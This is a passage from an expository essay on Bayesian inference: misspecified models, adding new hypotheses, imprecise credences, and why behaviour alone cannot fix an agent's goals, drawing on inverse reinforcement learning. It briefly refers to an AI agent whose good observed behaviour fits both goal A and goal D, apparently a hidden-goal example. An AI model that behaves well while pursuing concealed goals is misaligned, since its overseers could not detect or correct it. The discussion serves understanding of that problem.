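where the sum runs over the possible outcomes x of one observation. This is the average number of bits per observation from Hawthorne's theorem, with H as the rival. If the coin is fair, the divergence is 0.029 bits for 0.4 and 0.126 bits for 0.7. The hypothesis of 0.4 therefore gains about 0.096 bits on its rival with each toss. Over 100 tosses that comes to 9.6 bits, and 2⁹·⁶ is roughly 800.

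The closest hypothesis can still give the wrong answer to the question we care about. Suppose a coin has a 0.55 chance of heads, and a reasoner who wants to know which side it favours considers only two hypotheses, that the chance is 0.4 or 0.7. The divergence is 0.066 bits for 0.4 and 0.072 bits for 0.7, so 0.4 is slightly closer. After 2,000 tosses with 1,100 heads, the odds are about 3,800 to 1 for 0.4. The reasoner becomes nearly certain that the coin favours tails, although it actually favours heads and has landed heads more often.

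A different problem arises when two listed hypotheses are equally close to the truth, as 0.4 and 0.6 are if the coin is fair. Each head multiplies the odds for 0.6 by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5, so the odds depend only on how many more heads than tails there are. After 10,000 tosses the average gap is about 80, which gives odds of around 10¹⁴ to 1 for one of the two hypotheses. Luck determines which one, and if the tosses go on for long enough, the reasoner will become just as certain of the other.

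Statisticians often work with models they know to be false, hoping that the closest one will at least predict well. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, showed by simulation that this hope can fail. They tossed a fair coin to generate each point. On heads, they chose x at random between −1 and 1 and set y to random noise around zero. On tails, they put the point at exactly (0, 0). They then fitted curves to the points using a standard method that assumes the noise is equally strong everywhere.

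That assumption is false here, because the points at (0, 0) have no noise. But the list did contain a very good hypothesis, the flat line y = 0, which had a substantial prior and the smallest divergence, and gave the best predictions of y. The posterior nevertheless favoured wiggly curves. In experiments where the models could be as complex as the data seemed to require, the posterior moved to ever more complex models as the sample grew, and the predictions stayed poor. When the noise was equally strong everywhere, ordinary Bayesian updating did very well.

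The points at (0, 0) caused the problem, even though they lie exactly on the right line and seem like the most helpful data. Grünwald and van Ommen explain that an average over many hypotheses can behave very differently from any one of them. An average over wiggly curves can give the data a higher probability than the flat line does while predicting y less accurately. Updating favours the curves because it favours whatever gives the data a high probability.

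This doesn't contradict Berk's theorem, which has conditions, but it shows that those conditions matter in ordinary problems. Grünwald and van Ommen say further study is needed to know how often this happens with real data. For a list with one model of limited complexity, the posterior eventually concentrated on the flat line, but only with vastly more data than a correct model would have needed.

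Their remedy is to slow the reasoner's learning by raising each likelihood to a power η (eta) between 0 and 1 before she updates. With η = 1 this is ordinary updating, and with η = 0 she ignores the evidence. They also propose a method for choosing η from the data. In one curve-fitting experiment, it chose about 0.4 and predicted almost as well as possible. In the coin example, an η of 0.4 would reduce the odds for the false hypothesis from 794 to 1 to about 14 to 1. The mistake would be smaller, but the fair coin would still be missing from her list.

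### Adding hypotheses as people think of them

Hawthorne's answer in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is to "peel off" each new hypothesis from the catch-all. If the catch-all has a prior of 0.10 and someone proposes a hypothesis that deserves 0.04, the catch-all keeps 0.06 and the other priors stay the same. We can calculate the new hypothesis's likelihood, so less of the total probability now depends on the catch-all's likelihood, which we can't calculate. Hawthorne thinks the catch-all's influence should shrink towards zero as more hypotheses are peeled off.

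His argument that the true hypothesis will approach a probability of one needs the catch-all's prior to shrink in this way. But peeling off several hypotheses doesn't show that little probability remains. Darwin's contemporaries could have peeled off every theory of heredity they knew and wrongly concluded that the remainder was negligible. John Earman, who called the procedure "shaving off", also worried that later theories have to share whatever probability is left, so each new group would start with less than the one before, however good its theories were.

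Timing also creates a problem, because the inspector has already seen the five positives when she thinks of contamination. Conditionalizing on something she already knows changes nothing, so it is unclear how the positives can support the new hypothesis. Clark Glymour raised this "problem of old evidence" in 1980. Wenmackers and Romeijn point out that her situation is even worse in standard Bayesianism, because a hypothesis that wasn't on the list has a probability of zero.

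One proposal, "open-minded" Bayesianism, adds a rule for new hypotheses. It assigns a positive prior to the catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the listed hypotheses is true, but doesn't require a value for that prior. In the "vocal" version, the reasoner uses symbols for the catch-all's unknown prior and likelihood and carries them through every calculation. In the "silent" version, she states all her probabilities conditional on one of the listed hypotheses being true. In both versions, adding a hypothesis leaves the ratios between the old hypotheses' probabilities unchanged.

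The inspector can therefore give contamination a prior of, say, 0.001, divide the rest equally between "careful" and "careless", and update on the five positives as if contamination had been on the list from the start. The posterior for contamination is 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.4995 × 0.00032), or about 0.86. "Careless" drops from near certainty to 0.14, although it is still three million times as probable as "careful".

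This verdict seems right, and the silent version also describes the inspector's earlier position well. She was entitled to say that if the kitchen was either careful or careless, it was almost certainly careless, but she would risk error if she dropped that condition.

But letting old evidence count in favour of new hypotheses has a drawback, because people can design a hypothesis to fit whatever has already happened. In *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) asked whether an open-minded reasoner will still converge to the truth once the true hypothesis is on her list. She will if the number of new hypotheses has a finite limit, because after the last one arrives she is an ordinary Bayesian with a fixed list, but she may not if new hypotheses never stop arriving.

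A small version of their counterexample uses a fair coin. The reasoner's list includes the hypothesis "fair", and she has seen 20 tosses. Someone then proposes that the coin was bound to produce exactly those 20 results and will land heads 90% of the time after that. The 20 results had a probability of 1 under this new hypothesis and about one in a million under "fair". Even if the new hypothesis gets a prior of only 1 in 10,000, it ends up ahead of "fair" by 105 to 1, and the reasoner expects heads on the next toss with a probability of about 0.9.

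The new hypothesis then does badly, and typically loses its lead after nine or so further tosses. But someone can then propose another that fits all the tosses so far. The reasoner can't prevent this by giving each new hypothesis half the prior of the last, because the advantage of a perfect fit over "fair" doubles with every toss, so the next proposer only has to wait a little longer. Her predictions can keep jumping away from one half forever, even though the truth is on her list the whole time. Sterkenburg and de Heide think the greater danger is that new theories keep getting too much probability, whereas Earman feared they would get too little.

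Sterkenburg and de Heide treat a new hypothesis as if its past predictions had been exactly as good as the reasoner's own. Its posterior when it joins the list then equals its prior, and only later evidence can raise it. If all new hypotheses must also share a limited reserve of prior probability, the reasoner's forecasts of the next observation will converge to the true probabilities with probability 1 once the true hypothesis is on the list. They leave open whether the same holds for forecasts about the whole future.

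For the inspector, this rule looks too strict. Contamination would join her list at 0.001 despite the five positives she has already seen, and she would need five more positive dishes to raise it to 0.76. Anyone could have proposed contaminated strips before the meal, unlike the coin hypothesis, which nobody would have proposed without seeing those 20 tosses. Ignoring old evidence makes sense for hypotheses that people build to fit it, but it can discard useful evidence for others. Instead of testing more dishes, she can dip a strip in sterile water, which will turn it positive only if the strips are faulty.

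### Testing the whole list

All these remedies begin after someone has thought of a new hypothesis. Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi, in a 2013 paper on the philosophy of Bayesian statistics, argue that updating can't prompt a reasoner to look for one, since it only moves probability around within a model. They say statisticians should also check the model as a whole, which they can do by simulating new data many times from the fitted model and seeing whether the real data look like the simulations.

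The reasoner who was 800 to 1 in favour of a 0.4 chance of heads can run this check. If that hypothesis is true, 100 tosses produce 50 or more heads only 2.7% of the time, so getting 50 is mild evidence against it. The probability of 500 or more heads in 1,000 tosses is about one in ten billion. Getting 500 therefore shows that the hypothesis is badly wrong, even though the same tosses raised her odds for it over the rival to 10²⁹ to 1. She can learn this without a likelihood for the catch-all.

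A check like this doesn't give the probability that the list is incomplete or identify what is missing. It also depends on which feature of the data we examine. If a coin alternates strictly between heads and tails, the number of heads exactly fits a fair coin. Counting how often the result changes from one toss to the next would expose the problem, but someone has to think of counting that. If the engineer had left the hidden defect off her list, no check of her results at 200 bar could have revealed it.

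Neither updating nor checking supplies the missing hypothesis, so some critics think Bayesians have neglected the most important part of reasoning. Contributors to LessWrong, an internet forum where many people use Bayesian updating as a guide to everyday thinking, have argued about this for years. Critics there say that in real research the true hypothesis is usually not yet under consideration, and that the hard part is finding any hypothesis that explains the data. They add that scientists give a hypothesis more credit for predicting data in advance than for fitting old data, while Bayes' rule treats the two the same. The coin counterexample lends some support to this second complaint.

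The forum post *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* defends updating but says that people often start too early. To work out how probable the evidence is under a hypothesis, we have to understand the hypothesis well enough to imagine in detail a world where it is true. For example, detectives who have no idea how anyone could have committed a murder can't say how probable the clues are if a particular suspect did it. They first need to find the weapon and establish the time of death. The post allows that we can sometimes compare a single hypothesis with "I don't know", but recommends having at least two that explain most of the evidence. The earlier calculation, in which the posterior could lie anywhere from 0.08 to 1, supports that advice.

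Defenders of Bayesianism can concede that it doesn't generate hypotheses. Sterkenburg and de Heide paraphrase a remark of de Finetti's, by way of Lindley, that reasoning with a statistical model is mere calculation, while constructing the model takes thought. On this view, the critics have found a limit of the method, not an error in it. But it would be an error to report a posterior without mentioning the list of hypotheses it depends on. The inspector can truthfully write that her results fit a careless kitchen far better than a careful one, but she should test the strips before closing the restaurant.

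## Conclusions that hold for every reasonable prior

The food inspector started from even odds between a careful kitchen and a careless one. She would have struggled to justify exactly even odds, but the choice hardly mattered. If those were the only two possibilities, someone who began by thinking "careful" a thousand times more probable would still have ended up favouring "careless" by about 3,200 to 1. So perhaps nobody has to defend a single prior. We could instead work out what follows from every reasonable prior, and be confident only of the conclusions they all support.

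### A bound on the posterior ratio

Hawthorne's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how much evidence this takes. Suppose everyone agrees that a rival R was initially between q and r times as probable as the favoured hypothesis H. If LR is the likelihood ratio of R to H, the odds form of Bayes' rule gives

q × LR ≤ P(R | E) / P(H | E) ≤ r × LR

Suppose reasonable people's prior odds for R over H range from 1:1,000 to 1,000:1, and the likelihood ratio is one in a million. Their posterior odds then range from one in a billion to one in a thousand. Their odds still differ by up to a factor of a million, as they did before, but none of them gives R a probability above about 0.001.

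Confidence in H depends only on the upper limit, r. If r is 1,000, the coin that landed heads 72 times in 100 could still have a 5% chance of being fair, so a cautious group would want more tosses. The limits also add up across rivals. If ten rivals are each at most a thousandth as probable as H, then H has a probability of at least 0.99, but with a thousand such rivals it could be as low as 0.5.

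When the likelihood ratio is 1, the posterior range equals the prior range. Suppose the reasonable priors for the AI agent's goals include those of the two observers and the one that favoured A over D by 99 to 1. After any amount of observed good behaviour, the probability of A could be anything from 0.2 to 0.99, so the only confident conclusion these priors share is "A or D".

Statisticians use the same idea in robust Bayesian analysis, where they repeat a calculation with a range of priors and report the range of results. For example, one convenient type of prior for a coin works like a record of imaginary earlier tosses. Someone whose prior is worth a heads and b tails gives the next toss a probability of heads of

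(a + heads seen) / (a + b + tosses seen)

Suppose a statistician allows every prior equivalent to at most ten imaginary coin tosses. After four heads in four real tosses, the probability of another head is anywhere from 0.29 to 1, depending on the prior. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, it is between 0.495 and 0.505 for every allowed prior.

### Imprecise credences

A statistician can treat this as a safety check while personally holding one precise prior. Isaac Levi, Peter Walley and James Joyce go further and think that a rational person's own state of belief is sometimes a set of probability functions, which philosophers call an imprecise credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee. Each member has precise opinions and updates them by conditionalization, and the person definitely believes only what all the members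 agree on.

The main reason to use a spread of probabilities is that evidence is often too thin to support an exact number. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) gives an example in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It would be odd to insist on a 54% probability that the next object will be toothpaste, and more computing power wouldn't help to settle on a number. Joyce holds that a spread of probabilities is the proper response to such evidence.

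A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. We might give heads a probability of 1/2 because we have tossed a coin thousands of times, or because we know nothing about the coin. Defenders of precise probabilities reply that the difference shows up in how we respond to new evidence. One more head barely changes the first probability, but it raises the second to 2/3 if we had spread our probability evenly over all possible biases.

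That reply doesn't explain some common betting preferences. Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single set of probabilities fits both preferences if people simply maximise their expected winnings, since the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the opposite. With imprecise credences, we can say that these people prefer bets whose chances they know. (They may also just suspect that whoever offers the bet has rigged the urn.)

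### Modesty and inertia

Belot objected that Bayesians have to be certain they will converge to the truth. Weatherson (2015), in *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision*, accepts this as a good argument against precise Bayesians but argues that it doesn't neatly extend to imprecise ones and is therefore a reason to prefer imprecision.

A set of priors that contains both Ann's and Bob's, from the example of the stranger's coin, is modest. Ann thinks there is a 50% chance that the coin is double-headed. If it is, Bob will never find out, because he is certain that it is fair. Someone who holds this set therefore isn't certain that every prior in it will lead to the truth.

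In *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues reject Weatherson's starting point. They argue that Belot's standard of modesty is self-defeating because it requires extreme opinions about long-run frequencies. They propose instead that modest people with rival scientific opinions let new facts resolve their disputes.

By that standard, the committee of Ann and Bob does badly, because no number of heads will make them agree. Bob's prior makes the committee modest but also stops it from learning.

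The problem is worse for a set that contains every prior. Suppose the evidence favours H over its only rival by a million to one. Prior odds of a million to one against H become even, but prior odds of a billion to one against become a thousand to one against. However strong the evidence is, some prior in the set is low enough that H remains improbable. The range of probabilities for H is 0 to 1 both before and after the evidence, which philosophers call belief inertia.

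Removing the most extreme priors may not be enough. Joyce mentioned, without endorsing it, admitting only priors that leave every range of biases possible and give the first toss a probability of heads within some limits, say 0.1 to 0.9. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, proves that the set's range of probabilities for heads would then never become narrower than those limits. The set would include, for example, a prior equivalent to having seen 8.9 million heads and 1.1 million tails, which still gives heads a probability of 0.89 after 500 heads in 1,000 real tosses. More tosses would eventually change that probability substantially, but the set always contains a prior that changes more slowly.

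The statistician avoided this by limiting the number of imaginary tosses to ten. Vallinder suggests limiting the ratio of imaginary heads to tails instead, but that can't be enough. It limits a prior's initial estimate but not how many real tosses it takes to change that estimate, so his own theorem applies.

Joyce accepts inertia for a coin we know nothing about, because we then also have no view about how tosses should change our minds. That is plausible for one coin, but Vallinder argues that if a rational person must begin with every prior compatible with having no evidence, her range of probabilities will stay at 0 to 1 for any claim that her evidence doesn't logically prove or refute. Requiring her to match her probabilities to known chances doesn't help, because she would first have to learn the chances.

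Walley considered the set of all priors a trivial model of ignorance and pointed out that slightly smaller sets allow learning. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, likewise argues that inertia is not a problem for a large class of imprecise credences.

Another remedy changes the updating rule so that a reasoner discards priors that made the evidence far too improbable. The stubborn prior above made the 1,000 tosses more than 10²⁰⁰ times less probable than a fair coin does, so the reasoner would discard it. Vallinder objects that with a fixed cut-off, the order of the evidence can affect the result, and the reasoner might have to discard every prior. Radzvilas, in *Ambiguity coherence and performance*, discusses a recent rule, Alpha Cut, that avoids some of the main criticisms of ordinary imprecise updating. But no rule of this type can settle the odds between goals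 A and D. The two observers' priors gave the agent's behaviour the same probability, 0.5, so the rule could not discard one and keep the other.

### Evidence that widens the range

With imprecise credences, learning something can also make a person's opinion less definite. Roger White's example uses a fair coin and a claim X that we know nothing about, such as a sentence in a language we can't read. Someone who knows whether X is true writes "X" on one side of the coin and "not X" on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. We can't tell which side is heads. The coin lands with "X" facing up.

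Before the toss, every member of our committee gave heads a probability of 1/2. Now "X" is facing up, so the coin landed heads if and only if X is true. A member who gave X a probability of 0.9 therefore now gives heads 0.9, and one who gave X 0.1 gives heads 0.1. If the committee's probabilities for X ranged from 0 to 1, its probabilities for heads now do too. This widening, called dilation, would also have happened if "not X" had landed face up.

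White finds this absurd, because if we know that our range will be 0 to 1 whatever we see, it should be 0 to 1 already. But under each probability function in the set, the expected future probability is still 1/2. A function that moves to 0.9 when we see "X" would have moved to 0.1 had we seen "not X". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people with different precise opinions about X would drift apart in the same way without anyone being unreasonable. Eva and Stern's *Comparative Opinion Loss* shows that similar losses of opinion occur in a much broader class of theories, so such losses aren't peculiar to imprecise credences.

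Dilation limits what we can conclude from agreement between priors. All the priors in the set agreed about heads before the toss, but a single observation made them disagree. A conclusion that every admissible prior supports may lose that support after further observations, even if none of them points clearly against it.

### Elga's two bets

Elga thinks that imprecise credences permit foolish choices. Suppose your range for rain tomorrow is 10% to 80%, you care only about money, and you know that someone will offer you these bets one after the other:

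- Bet A: you lose $10 if it rains and win $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B: you win $15 if it rains and lose $10 if it doesn't.

Taking both bets guarantees a profit of $5, so refusing both makes no sense. Anyone with a precise probability of rain will accept at least one, because bet A has a positive expected value if that probability is below 60%, and bet B has one if it is above 40%. But the members of your committee disagree about each bet. Their expected values for A range from a gain of $12.50 to a loss of $5, and for B from a loss of $7.50 to a gain of $10. If you may decline any bet the committee disagrees about, you may decline both.

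If you bet as if your probability of rain were 45%, the midpoint of your range, a ticket that pays $100 if it rains would be worth exactly $45 to you. Elga objects that evidence too vague to support an exact probability shouldn't determine an exact price either.

Another rule is to choose the option with the best worst-case expected value, taking your later choices into account. If you refuse A, you will also refuse B and end up with nothing. If you accept A, you will then accept B, because that turns a possible expected loss of $5 into a certain gain of $5. The rule therefore tells you to take both. Elga concedes in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that this rule escapes his argument, but points out that it sometimes requires people to pay to avoid information.

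Suppose you are offered a bet on White's coin that wins $12 if the coin landed heads and loses $10 if it landed tails. Before you look, every committee member values the bet at $1. Once you see which claim is facing up, the bet's worst-case value is a loss of $10, so you would refuse it. You would therefore pay up to $1 not to look.

Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Levi accepted that someone may refuse both bets. Carr, by contrast, argues that precise credences, combined with uncertainty about which credences are rational, can do everything imprecise ones can.

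Elga's argument is compatible with checking a conclusion against many priors. He argues that each rational person must have precise probabilities, but allows that different people might rationally have different ones. His bets also cause trouble only when the best choice depends on the prior. If the same choice is best under every admissible prior, nobody needs a special rule to make it.

The dispute matters for some large practical questions. According to one recent argument, we are unaware of so many possible consequences of our actions that someone who wants to help everyone impartially has no reason to prefer any action to another. The argument relies on imprecise probabilities, where some priors may imply that an action does more good than harm and others the reverse. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, an Effective Altruism Forum post summarising Elga's paper, Grilo (2026)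 dismisses the argument on the ground that probabilities should be precise. Given Elga's concession, this seems premature, and it would be better to ask whether all the priors that imply the action does more harm than good are reasonable.

### Choosing which priors to admit

If nobody can show which prior is right, it may also be impossible to show which priors are reasonable. Vallinder argues that any set of priors small enough to allow learning goes beyond the evidence, the same objection Joyce raised against precise priors. Vallinder suggests that imprecise Bayesians might have to admit that the choice of set is largely subjective.

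However, more evidence can often make up for a mistake about the limits of the set. Suppose we allowed prior odds of up to 1,000 to 1 against the warped coin, and a critic says we should have allowed a million to 1. To satisfy the critic, we need a likelihood ratio 1,000 times larger. That is about 10 bits of evidence, which takes about 53 more tosses on average if the coin is warped. Arbitrary limits are therefore tolerable when we can collect more evidence that distinguishes the hypotheses. We can't do this for A and D, so the limits completely determine the answer.

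Likelihoodists avoid choosing priors. They hold that evidence favours one hypothesis over another if the evidence is more probable under the first, and that the likelihood ratio measures how strongly. They report only that ratio, which readers can combine with whatever prior odds they can defend.

But a likelihood ratio alone isn't enough to determine what anyone should believe. A positive result on the HIV test favours infection by about 20 to 1 for every patient, yet the high-risk patient probably was infected and the low-risk one very probably wasn't. The ratio also favours hypotheses that people invent to fit the data, such as the claim that the coin was bound to produce exactly the 100 results it did. Most people would reject that claim as absurd, but they need a prior to do so.

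## Why behaviour alone does not fix a purpose

A goal hypothesis is a claim about what an agent is trying to bring about. It gives the agent's actions no definite probability until we add assumptions about the agent's beliefs, abilities and habits of error. For example, the probability that an agent that wants coffee will take coffee depends on whether it knows which pot holds the coffee, whether it can reach that pot, and how often it makes mistakes. Likelihoodists can leave the prior to their readers because they assume that anyone can work out the likelihoods. That assumption is fair for a blood test, but not for a goal hypothesis on its own.

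Suppose an agent has a choice of coffee or tea every day and takes coffee nine times in ten. Here are three explanations:

- It wants coffee and errs one time in ten.
- It wants tea and errs nine times in ten.
- It has no preference and always uses the left-hand pot, which holds coffee nine days in ten.

If we see only which drink the agent takes, all three explanations give coffee a probability of 0.9, so the likelihood ratio between any two of them is 1. The tea explanation would be true of someone who wants tea and doesn't know that a colleague usually swaps the labels on the pots.

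To get a likelihood for the goal itself, we have to average over everything that might lead from the goal to an action. Call this the planner:

P(behaviour | goal) = Σ P(behaviour | goal and planner) × P(planner | goal)

Suppose we are 95% sure that the agent errs one time in ten, whichever drink it wants, and allow a 5% chance that it errs nine times in ten. The first coffee then favours "wants coffee" over "wants tea" by about 6 to 1. After ten choices, nine of them coffee, the ratio is almost exactly 19 to 1, which is the ratio of the 95% and 5% we assumed for the two error rates. If the pattern continues, it will still be 19 to 1 after ten thousand choices. The choices show that the agent either wants coffee and rarely errs or wants tea and usually errs, but they can't show which.

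### Interpretation and charity

Philosophers reached this problem by asking how we understand other people. In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), Donald Davidson explained an action by a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. In his example, a man flips a switch to light a room and unknowingly alerts a prowler outside. A man who wanted to scare the prowler off could have made the same movement. To tell which goal a man had, we need to know whether he believed anyone was there.

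Davidson later argued that interpreters can make progress only by being charitable, that is, by assuming that other people are mostly right about the world and mostly reasonable. David Lewis, in "Radical Interpretation" (1974), imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and have to work out his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. Lewis's rules for doing this included a version of charity and a requirement that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.

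Davidson and Lewis disagreed about how much these rules leave open. Davidson compared the remaining freedom to the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, which record the same temperature in different ways. Lewis thought that a proof that the rules allowed two perfect but different interpretations of Karl would only show that we had not yet found all the rules. Davidson's comparison suits some ambiguities about goals. For example, adding 5 to the value of every outcome does not change what an agent would choose. But the comparison does not suit an ambiguity between wanting coffee and wanting tea, because those are different desires.

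Daniel Dennett turned charity into a method of prediction, which he called the intentional stance. We treat a system as rational, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. This works well for a chess computer, since we can often predict its reply by looking for a good move. On Dennett's view, any system we can reliably predict in this way really has beliefs and desires.

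The principle of charity provides the missing likelihoods by giving "wants tea, usually errs" a very low prior. We have good grounds for doing this with people, because we can ask coffee drinkers what they wanted, and we know from experience how rarely we pick up the wrong drink. With an unfamiliar kind of agent, we would need other evidence about its planner.

### Sober's objection to design arguments

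Elliott Sober made a similar objection to arguments that living things have a designer. William Paley compared the eye to a watch, and argued that both are much more probable if someone designed them than if they arose by chance. Sober replied that the probability of the eye under the design hypothesis depends on what the designer wanted and could do. A designer who wanted animals to see well might make eyes like ours, while one with other plans might make no eyes.

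Paley's opponents can make the same mistake. Stephen Jay Gould argued that a sensible designer would never have produced the panda's "thumb", a clumsy outgrowth of a wrist bone. To argue this, Gould also had to assume he knew what the designer would want.

We could guarantee a high likelihood by supposing that the designer wanted exactly the eye we observe. But we could make a similar supposition for any observation, as we did with the hypothesis that a coin was bound to produce exactly the hundred results it did. Sober therefore asks for evidence about the designer's goals and abilities that doesn't come from the eye itself. We have such evidence for watches because we know a lot about watchmakers.

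Archaeologists can recognise some objects as tools without knowing what they were for, because they already know what sort of things people make and what marks people's methods leave on stone. This partial model of the maker lets them conclude that someone made an object, but not that it was made for scraping hides.

### Inferring rewards from actions

Inverse reinforcement learning is the inference of a reward function from behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each state or action and stands for what an agent wants. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward function is given and the agent looks for a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, that gives it the highest expected total

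r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the first reward, r₁ the next, and so on. The discount factor γ is less than 1 and makes later rewards count for less. In the inverse problem, we observe the policy and try to recover the rewards.

If we only wanted to predict the agent in familiar surroundings, we could copy its policy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) explain in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that we need the rewards to predict what it will do when the environment changes. So the choice between two reward functions that fit the agent's current behaviour equally well may matter a great deal later.

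Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. The set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, because every policy then earns the same total and is therefore optimal. To get around this, they chose a reward function that makes the observed policy beat the alternatives by as much as possible. That excludes the zero reward, but it also assumes that the agent cares strongly about its choices, which may not be true.

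A less obvious ambiguity is potential-based shaping, which Ng and two colleagues described in 1999. Assign any number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state s. Then replace the reward R for moving from s to s′ by

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The optimal policies stay the same because we subtract at each step the potential we added at the one before. Of these potentials, only the starting state's remains in the discounted total, and it doesn't depend on what the agent does.

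For example, an agent starts at home, and the street outside leads to a café, where its trip ends. It gets a reward of 1 for entering the café and 0 for everything else, and γ is 0.9. If the street has a potential of 10 and home and the café have potentials of 0, the new reward function gives 0.9 × 10 = 9 for stepping into the street and 1 − 10 = −9 for entering the café. The trip to the café is worth 9 + 0.9 × (−9) = 0.9, the same as before. Each step spent staying in the street gives −1, and if the agent stays forever, these discounted rewards add up to −9 and cancel what it gained by going out. The agent therefore walks straight to the café under both reward functions, although the second seems to describe an agent that loves the street and dreads the café.

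Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, don't try to pick a single reward function. They start with a prior over reward functions and update it on the agent's actions, so the result is a probability distribution. The likelihood of an action a in state s is

P(a | s, R) = exp(α Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(α Q(s, b))

where the sum runs over all available actions b. Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a and then acts optimally. The number α says how reliably the agent picks better actions. At α = 0 it chooses at random, and as α grows it almost always takes the best action.

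If an agent chooses coffee over tea nine times in ten, α times the difference in Q between coffee and tea must be about 2.2, the natural logarithm of 9. The difference could be 1 with α at 2.2, or 0.1 with α at 22, so we can't tell from the choices whether the agent has a strong preference or chooses carefully. The difference could also be −1 with α at −2.2, which describes an agent that values tea more but usually picks coffee. The method rules this out by assuming that α is positive, which means that the agent tends to choose what it values more. Like the principle of charity, this assumption is part of the likelihood before we observe any data.

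### Why simplicity doesn't pick out the right pair

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that we cannot drop that assumption and let simplicity decide between explanations. They treat an agent as a reward function and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. If we know nothing about the planner, behaviour rules out no reward function, because for any reward function, some planner turns it into the observed policy.

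They then measure the complexity of each pair by its shortest program, as Solomonoff did. Three of the simplest pairs are useless:

- The agent wants nothing, and its planner produces the observed policy whatever the reward is.
- The agent gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever it in fact does, and its planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The agent gets a reward of −1 for doing whatever it in fact does, and its planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

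Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy, so no pair of planner and reward that fits the behaviour can have a much shorter description than the policy itself. Each useless pair can be described by the policy plus a few lines of code, so its description is close to the shortest possible.

A sensible account of a person has to include more detail. When people had just looked at the last digits of their social security numbers, those digits affected how much they were willing to pay for goods. A sensible planner would have to specify how large that effect is for chocolate and how large for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair is probably much more complex than the useless ones, but say that their arguments for this are mostly qualitative. The argument also requires a "reasonable" programming language, since in a contrived one the sensible pair could have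 the shortest description.

Their other result doesn't need the conjecture. If we reverse the sign of every reward in the sensible pair, and also reverse the planner so that it pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives, the two reversals cancel. The new pair produces the same behaviour in every environment, and its description is about as long. If the reversals add ten bits, Solomonoff's prior favours the sensible pair by about a thousand to one. But those odds depend on the programming language, and no behaviour could correct them.

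A perfectly reversed agent is as contrived as a grue emerald, and we know of nothing that would produce one, but milder versions are common. Someone who buys cigarettes every week may want to smoke, or may want to quit and lack the willpower. Armstrong and Mindermann note that failing to reach an achievable goal doesn't mean a person wanted to fail.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people can judge each other's wishes, and often agree, because they share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They add that these assumptions don't come from observing behaviour. But people don't always agree. The paper cites work in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and experiments in which people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational. Some participants changed their minds after hearing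 an argument.

### What narrows the field

If we can justify an assumption about the planner, observing the agent in different conditions can tell us a lot about its reward function. If we lower the discount factor in the café example from 0.9 to 0.5 without changing either reward function, an agent with the original rewards still goes to the café. An agent with the altered rewards never goes in, because the café is now worth 9 − 4.5 = 4.5, while staying in the street forever is worth 9 − 1 = 8.

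Cao and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. They assume that the agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for varying its actions. Its choices are then partly random, and the proportions show how much better one option is than another. For coffee and tea,

log [P(coffee) / P(tea)] = (difference in immediate reward + γ × difference in expected future value) / λ

where λ is the size of the bonus. One agent's choices reveal only the sum of the two differences. But suppose a second agent has the same reward function and no interest in the future, so that its γ is 0, and it takes coffee only half the time. Then the drinks themselves are equally good, and the first agent must have preferred coffee for what came afterwards, such as the company around the coffee machine.

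A policy contains too little information to determine a reward function. With 100 states and 4 actions in each, a reward function consists of 400 numbers. The policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, because the probabilities of the four actions in each state must add up to one. That leaves 100 numbers free, one for each state. Cao and colleagues show that observing two agents with the same rewards but different discount factors or environments is typically enough to determine the reward function up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates their condition in terms of shaping, as the requirement that no change of potentials fits both sets of observations, apart from trivial cases.

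The theorem assumes that we know both policies exactly, along with the environments, the discount factors and λ. In practice we would have to estimate the policies, and unless the two cases differ enough, small errors in the estimates can cause large errors in the rewards. We also have to be right that both agents want the same thing and pursue it in the assumed way. If they don't, there may be no reward function that fits both. We would then at least know that some assumption was wrong, but we can't count on such a warning, because the reversed pair passes every test of this kind.

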